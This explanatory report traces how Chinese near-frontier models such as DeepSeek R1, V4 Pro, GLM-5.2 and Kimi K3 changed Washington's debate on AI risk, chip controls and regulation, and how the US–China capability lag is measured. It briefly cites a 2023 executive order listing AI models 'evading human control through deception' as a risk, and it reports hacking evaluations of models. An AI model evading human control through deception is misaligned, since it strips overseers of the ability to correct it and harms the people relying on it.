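# How near-frontier Chinese AI models changed the debate on AI risk in Washington

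## What did Washington argue about AI risk before a Chinese model came close?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones, and let anyone download it. Other Chinese developers have since come within months of the American leaders. Before R1, officials and lawmakers in Washington assumed China was years behind when they argued about the dangers of AI. Most positions relied on that assumption in disputes that are still open, including whether to sell advanced chips to China, whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States, how far to regulate American developers, and whether anyone should slow down AI development.

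### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A *fast follower* is a developer that reaches a leader's level of capability soon after the leader, usually at lower cost. The *lag* is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. It depends on how capability is measured, so careful estimates for the same month can differ.

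An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot take back those copies, whereas it can change or withdraw a model that it offers only as an online service, or close a customer's account. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

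*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and comes mostly from specialised chips. *Export controls* are US rules that require a licence to sell listed goods, such as these chips, to certain buyers, or forbid the sale. The Commerce Department's *Entity List* names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*CAISI*) evaluates AI models.

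*Pre-emption* is when a federal law or order overrides state laws, in this case laws on AI. For example, nutrition labels on food look the same across the country because Congress barred states from requiring different ones. The *race argument* is the claim that restraining American AI developers is not worthwhile because China would gain from it.

### An argument older than ChatGPT

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history hostile to the race argument, traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A year later, when the Senate questioned Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that American firms would fall behind Chinese ones if Washington restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. In 2021 the National Security Commission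 on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, also cited the rivalry with China, but to argue for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking machines.

The premise that China was racing already supported both fewer limits on American companies and more limits on Chinese ones. These policies are compatible, but a person can want either without the other.

The Biden administration began by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It reasoned that frontier models need very large amounts of compute, so whoever controls the best chips can slow everyone else's training. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, later described the move as the "first time ever that we denied an entire country" a suite of semiconductors (The Washington Times, 2023). Ben Buchanan, who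 advised the White House on technology, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and his colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 on the controls, and he was proud that they had finished before most people were paying attention.

Some of the people behind the controls had come to the subject because they worried about AI itself. Transformer, citing a report in *WIRED*, names Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford before he worked for Schmidt's commission. It traces their overlap partly to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. CSET took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer discloses that it also receives money from the foundation.

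### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked for rules on AI. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) opened with his statement that government intervention "will be critical". In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman proposed that government consider licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing models above a certain capability threshold, along with testing before release. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI.

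Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who favoured a new agency, asked Altman what risks it might bring. Altman first said that an agency might "slow down American industry" and so let China, or some other rival, advance faster, according to the rush record in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He then said it might impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a small company could not. Altman still supported the proposal. When Welch compared a licence for an AI system to a licence for a nuclear reactor, Altman called it a great analogy.

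Altman's support for regulation was easy to read as commercial self-interest. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside him, warned the senators that heavy rules might only "keep out the little players". Marcus still wanted regulation, and he vouched for Altman's sincerity.

Senators used the race argument too, mostly against a pause. A recent letter from a group of technologists had called for a six-month moratorium on training systems beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the witnesses whether they would support one. Altman preferred requiring models to meet safety standards over a "calendar clock pause". Marcus had signed the letter, but said he would rather hold back mass deployment than research. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat chairing the hearing, objected that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead,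 though he also wanted safeguards. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race."

Blumenthal and Booker thought the race with China ruled out stopping AI development but not regulating it. Booker went on to ask for enforceable safety measures like those for cars. Hawley's concerns and proposed remedy had little to do with China. The harms he listed included lost jobs and privacy, manipulation, and the degradation of elections, and he wanted injured citizens to have the right to sue.

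### Safety and leadership in one order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) count more than 100 actions that the order required of over 50 federal bodies. Many concerned civil rights, consumers and workers. The part that matters most for catastrophic risk covered "dual-use foundation models".

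The definition, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. It gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
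- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

The first two dangers come from people misusing a model, while the third comes from the model itself. The inclusion of the third in a presidential order shows that safety advocates' concerns had reached the White House by late 2023.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Companies would have to share safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct industry for national defence (White House, 2023). These rules were much weaker than what Altman had suggested in May, because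 developers had to inform the government but did not need a licence.

Biden justified the order partly by rivalry. Its opening section says that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Yet he also promised to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, took a similar position. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* quotes him as saying that he did not want to let China get ahead but that there had to be "safety and protection" too.

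### A lead counted in years

A long lead over China made it easy to want both AI safety rules and continued American leadership. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on AI governance, argued that the risks of AI justified rules that might slow innovation, and that the American lead was large enough to absorb the delay. It judged that the chip controls "all but guarantee" that China would lack the semiconductors for the next generation of models.

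Helen Toner of CSET and two colleagues made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* a month after the Senate hearing. ChinaTalk's *Putting China’s Top LLMs to the Test* presents their article as a reply to Altman's warning about slowing American industry. According to CSET's summary, *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess*, the article argued that fear of China was no reason to leave AI unregulated, because Chinese language models lagged and relied heavily on American research. The article also examined the Chinese systems that had alarmed Americans. WuDao 2.0 had an enormous parameter count, but the figure was inflated because the system combined the predictions of several models. Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, had disappointed.

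Estimates of the lead varied a good deal:

- Jeffrey Ding, one of Toner's co-authors, told Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Chinese developers had matched OpenAI's GPT-3 one and a half to two years after its release.
- Raimondo, in a speech that Breaking Defense's *Game on* (2023) reported, put the United States "a couple of years ahead", and added that China must not catch up.
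- Schmidt's figure before R1 was two to three years, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China*.
- Some experts said three years or more in late 2022, as Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls in the *South China Morning Post*, a newspaper that the Chinese AI developer Alibaba owns.

Only Ding's figure comes with a description of how it was measured, and it concerned a model from 2020. It was decent evidence about the past, but using it as a forecast meant assuming that Chinese developers would stay equally far behind, and the chip controls made that assumption look safe.

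If both sides otherwise keep their pace, a rule that delays American developers by six months leaves them eighteen months ahead when their lead is two years, but puts them behind when it is four months. A long lead made testing and reporting acceptable, but apparently very little beyond that. Blumenthal and Booker dismissed a six-month pause in the same year that Raimondo counted the lead in years.

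### Four camps

Four groups recur in the disputes that followed. Their main concerns differ, so they can agree on one policy and disagree on the next.

*Safety advocates* worry first about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, whoever builds it. They include Toner, whom The Wire China's *Helen Toner on Setting the Rules for AI* (2024) describes as a leading advocate of regulation and a former member of OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the camp's work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, is also a safety advocate, but his company sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese developers that chip controls hold back.

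The *competitiveness camp* wants American AI firms to lead the world, so it wants few rules. Its members include David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2024 the firm funded a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, on the ground that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The chipmaker Nvidia also dislikes restrictions and wants to sell chips in China. The camp's best argument is that a country sets the terms for a technology only if the world uses its products, and it loses that position if its rules slow those products.

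*China hawks* want to limit the power of the Chinese state, including by restricting trade. The most prominent in Congress is John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Raimondo also made a hawkish argument when she said AI chips in the wrong hands were as deadly as any weapon. Defence contractors stand to benefit from this view. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

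*Populist critics* oppose the AI companies' power over jobs, families and communities. They include Hawley on the right and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, on the left. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley asked whether AI would serve the American people or "the power of the few". Politicians who take this position can expect to gain votes, much as the companies can expect to gain revenue from theirs.

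Some people belong to more than one camp. Amodei has called for tighter export controls because China might otherwise overtake the United States economically and militarily, an argument hawks also make. Sanders has asked for international cooperation on AI regulation, alongside Chinese scientists, a position many safety advocates share and most hawks oppose. Altman's position changed. Fortune (2025) reported that two years after he proposed licences, he returned to the Senate and argued that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI.

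### DeepSeek before it was famous

Almost nobody in these camps seems to have planned for a Chinese model that came close. Brian Chau, a startup founder who writes a newsletter on technology and politics, recalled in *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (2025) that "at no point in 2024 did I hear DeepSeek mentioned in Washington," in a passage he reprinted in From the New World. He estimated that common knowledge in the industry takes about two years to reach the capital.

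This is one participant's recollection, and he was criticizing Washington, which he thought was too attached to export controls. But it fits intelligence scholar Amy Zegart's remark in the Hoover Institution's *China’s AI Breakthrough* that R1 took the American government by surprise. People who followed Chinese AI closely had noticed more. In The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, a critic of Raimondo's speech pointed out that small American companies could build on open-weight models from China, though the critic granted that the top ones were still Western. When ChinaTalk tested China's leading language models in late 2023, more than a year before R1, it found one of them "really good".

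## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. In 2023, Raimondo said the United States was years ahead. The estimates vary a good deal, and the same Chinese model can be two months behind on one set of tests and almost seven on another.

### How to measure a lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to find the first American model that scored as well as the Chinese one and subtract the release dates. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. When CAISI tested it, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025, so CAISI reported a lag of about eight months.

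The difficulty is deciding what "scored as well" means, because models rank differently on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). CAISI covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with a technique from exam marking called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

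*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

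Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also merges many benchmarks into one score, but it measures the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted an older leader as "not clearly better" if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

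Epoch AI's four-month figure measures the gap between open and closed models, which is not quite the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. The two gaps were similar by early 2026 because Chinese developers made the strongest open models. In a separate comparison by country, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

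### One model, several lags

How far behind Chinese models appear depends heavily on the test, as GLM-5.2 shows. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the model on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it within weeks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same statistical method as before. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the blogger yaroslavvb, used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a private company's ranking that combines several hard benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested only hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and a few long simulated attacks on computer networks. The Claude Opus models in the table are Anthropic's.

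| Measure | American model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
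| Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from DeepSeek, which chose which of its results to publish. Those results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. CAISI is part of the American government and has no reason to flatter a Chinese company, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

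Contamination probably explains part of the difference. A model can score well from memory if its training data contains the questions from a public test, or close copies of them. Developers can also train for the style of a well-known test without seeing the answers. CAISI therefore built PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on a public set of competition mathematics problems they scored 97% and 100%. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern. It scored 42% on PortBench, and Opus 4.8, one of the two models Z.ai had compared it to, scored 61%.

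*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models often rent the models from outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly worse version. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. Scores also depend on small choices in the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends.

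American companies do not always release their best models, and Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results. Epoch lists this as another reason why the gap may be longer than its estimate of four months.

### What the same money buys

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word, and developers charge by the token. A model with a higher token limit can keep trying for longer, so testers usually give every model the same limit. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack. At list prices, one attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

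The same number of tokens therefore costs very different amounts depending on the model. Someone with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times. Repeated attempts are useful if the model occasionally succeeds, but not very useful if it always gets stuck in the same place. On average, V4 Pro performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models.

For ordinary office and programming work, price can matter more than the lag. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build an online coffee shop, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Most of the sites worked perfectly. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, so the cheap option need not be Chinese. CAISI found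 that V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more than a small OpenAI model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

### Why a 3% gap can be half a year

Some of the most widely quoted estimates give the performance gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Stanford AI Index for 2026 gives 2.7%. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

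A gap in scores does not translate into a gap in time, so these numbers don't show that China has nearly caught up. Many benchmarks stop at 100%, so the leading models score close together near the top even when their abilities differ. On one set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%, which means V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes. Harder or newer tests spread the models out again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a later ranking by Artificial Analysis in which the top American model had 65 points and the top Chinese one had 47, which is 28% lower. Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

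For policy, a lag in months is more useful than a percentage difference in test scores, because it estimates how long Washington has before a Chinese developer can do what an American one can do now. Percentages are fine for comparing two models on the same test on the same day.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The evidence on whether Chinese models are catching up is mixed. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed on a consistent set of tasks, from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025 to four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. But it warned that this did not show whether open models would soon match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two American models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded.

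CAISI's evaluations support the same conclusion, but less strongly. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, did worse on multi-step hacking and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, released that May, although it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. CAISI later estimated the overall lag at eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. Some of that two-month improvement may come from a change in the tests, because the GLM-5.2 report had no abstract-reasoning benchmark and V4 Pro had done badly on one.

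By contrast, Epoch's estimate of the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results with longer lags. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind on hacking. These tests are narrower than Epoch's general index, so they do not prove that the overall lag grew, but they make it hard to argue that it was about to disappear.

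### Kimi K3: weeks or months?

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Only 104 billion of them are active at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reports that the model contains 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and uses 16 of them at a time. This keeps a very large model affordable to run. Moonshot also claims that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor K2. Outsiders cannot easily check this, partly because Moonshot has not disclosed the training data, as NVIDIA notes in its description of the model.

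Moonshot advertised K3 for programming and for office work such as research reports and dashboards, and published scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 had led the Artificial Analysis index in mid-June, about a month before K3 appeared. Anyone who accepts the 35 benchmarks as a fair sample can say China was weeks behind, or even level.

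Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, largely accepted the scores. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) wrote that K3 typically matches or trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though he also noticed some brittleness. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so his acceptance of the scores is stronger evidence than his criticism.

A week after the release, the British and American testing bodies published hacking results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can write exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a computer) for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, *arbitrary code execution*,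 which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was the simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI had used for GLM-5.2. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable models completed it six or seven times.

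UK AISI and CAISI did not convert this into months, but GPT-5.5's release date gives a rough minimum. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 measured GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and K3 was still below that score in July. K3 was therefore at least twelve weeks behind at writing exploits, and may have been much further back. The uncertainty is large because the results are preliminary and K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone.

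Both answers can be correct because they are about different skills, so one doesn't refute the other. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set K3 beside that estimate as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3 was close to the leaders on other benchmarks, and the hacking results that followed were compatible with Amodei's estimate.

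It is unclear why K3 was so uneven. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests. Moonshot may also have put less effort into K3's hacking skills than into the work its customers pay for.

### Why following costs less than leading

Chinese developers are about half a year behind, a much shorter lag than their computing power alone would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is concerned about AI risk and sympathetic to slowing AI development.

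A developer that follows others saves the most by not having to find out what works. A leading developer pays for many failed experiments and doesn't know whether a more expensive model will be any better. Once it releases the model, everyone knows that the capability is achievable and roughly what a successful product looks like. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese developers can read about promising techniques, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy cheaper versions of the same training material. They can also use distillation or obtain secrets by spying.

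The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls over time, because methods improve and chips get cheaper. Epoch estimates that training V4 Pro took about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both are right, DeepSeek reached what CAISI considers the same level eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the frontier within a year.

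ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies. The second estimate is much less certain than the measured lag because it describes a situation nobody can observe. If it is about right, following American companies saves Chinese companies around seven months.

Following the leaders saves a developer money, but to overtake them it would have to pay for its own failed experiments. Chinese companies have less money for that. China's six leading AI developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because it is hard to charge much for a model that anyone can download.

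Cheap Chinese copies hurt the leading American labs' business. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. According to El Financiero, Polsia's founder told Bloomberg Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

### A steady lag behind a moving frontier

If the lag stays the same while American models improve, Chinese models are improving just as fast. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 143. By April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and GPT-5.5 scored 158. Kimi K2.6 was six points behind GPT-5.5 but nine points above the American frontier of sixteen months earlier.

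Chinese models have also become more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. On UK AISI's simulated network attack, the best open-weight model went from step 11 to step 17 between June and July 2026.

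Whether the gap between American and Chinese models matters more than the Chinese models' absolute capability depends on the risk in question. For a China hawk comparing the two countries' power, a stable six-month American lead is reassuring, and the same six months represents a larger advantage if American progress speeds up. The lead is less reassuring to a safety advocate worried about cyberattacks, because a hospital with weak defences is in danger once attackers have a model that can break in, even if a better American model exists.

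A longer lag would only postpone that danger. Tom's Hardware reported that the lag might grow to nine months as Washington blocked ways to rent chips and American companies guarded their models against distillation. Even with a nine-month lag, a Chinese developer could match the best American model of late 2026 by the second half of 2027.

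## What did DeepSeek R1 change in Washington in 2025?

DeepSeek R1 convinced Washington that China was close behind in AI, but it did not cause the retreat from AI safety rules. President Trump repealed Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out, a week before most politicians had heard of the model. R1 mostly gave people new arguments for policies they already wanted, though it probably helped change policy on open-weight models and on government testing of Chinese AI.

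### What DeepSeek released

The hedge-fund investor Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 four months earlier.

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a general language model it had finished in December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training made it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for that problem. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions for the first version, R1-Zero, but the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added readable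 examples and further training to make R1.

In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics (79.8% against 79.2% on the AIME) and in fixing real software bugs (49.2% against 48.9%). It scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on short factual questions (30% against 47%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

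DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, including for profit, whereas OpenAI sold o1 only as a service. DeepSeek kept its training data private, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the company described its training methods in more detail than usual.

### What the $6 million left out

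Much of the shock came from a claim that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced capabilities for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which gives $5.576 million.

DeepSeek wrote in the same report that this sum left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the 2,048 chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates of V3's cost, from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

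The $294,000 in that headline is the cost of turning V3-Base into R1. DeepSeek first disclosed it in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The two figures add up to about $5.9 million, so the $6 million that some newspapers gave as the cost of R1 is roughly right for the final training runs, but not for developing the model.

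DeepSeek had still trained V3 efficiently. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as V3 or worse, took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a less dramatic comparison in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. Amodei was defending his company's position, but in doing so he disclosed a commercially sensitive figure.

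### The market fall of 27 January

The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month before investors reacted to it. Over the weekend of 25 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17% to $118.58, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Edge Singapore put the loss in market value at $589 billion, more than twice the previous one-day record for an American company.

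The panic was mostly about AI. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7%, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday* (2025). Shares in power companies that expected to supply data centres also fell, with Constellation Energy down 20% and Vistra more than 25% by mid-afternoon, as McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. Investors apparently feared that if a good model needed so little computing power, AI companies would buy fewer chips and less electricity.

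### How the camps reacted

Trump told House Republicans the same day that R1 "should be a wakeup call for our industries". But when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called cheaper AI "a very good development". The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reprinted the exchange.

Senators disagreed about whether a free Chinese model would hurt or help the United States. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called its openness "good news" because American companies could build on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, saw security concerns and wanted to keep China from getting America's best models. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, blamed the Biden administration for impeding American AI. Chuck Schumer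 said China was catching up and Congress needed the warning.

The China hawks wanted tighter controls. John Moolenaar called for stronger restrictions on the technology DeepSeek relied on, and he and the senior Democrat on his committee asked the national security adviser to consider more chip controls. In April the committee published its investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. It accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, altering answers to suit the Communist Party and using tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek Unmasked* also said the company had probably copied American models through distillation, as OpenAI had alleged in January.

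The charge about data applies to DeepSeek's app and website, which store users' information in China. A company that downloads R1 and runs it on its own computers sends no data to DeepSeek. But the downloaded model can still censor its answers, because training can build censorship into the weights.

Banning DeepSeek from official devices mainly addressed the risk to data. The House's administrative office told staff not to use DeepSeek for official work, and the Navy told its personnel not to use it "in any capacity", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*. Texas, New York and Virginia soon banned it from state devices, and members of both parties introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices.

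Josh Hawley went much further. When he questioned Altman in 2023, his complaints about AI had little to do with China. But two days after the market fall, he introduced a bill to prohibit imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China, joint research with Chinese organisations, and investment in certain Chinese AI companies. The import ban could plausibly have covered an American who downloaded R1. Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". Few others in Congress wanted to cut ties so completely, and the bill did not advance.

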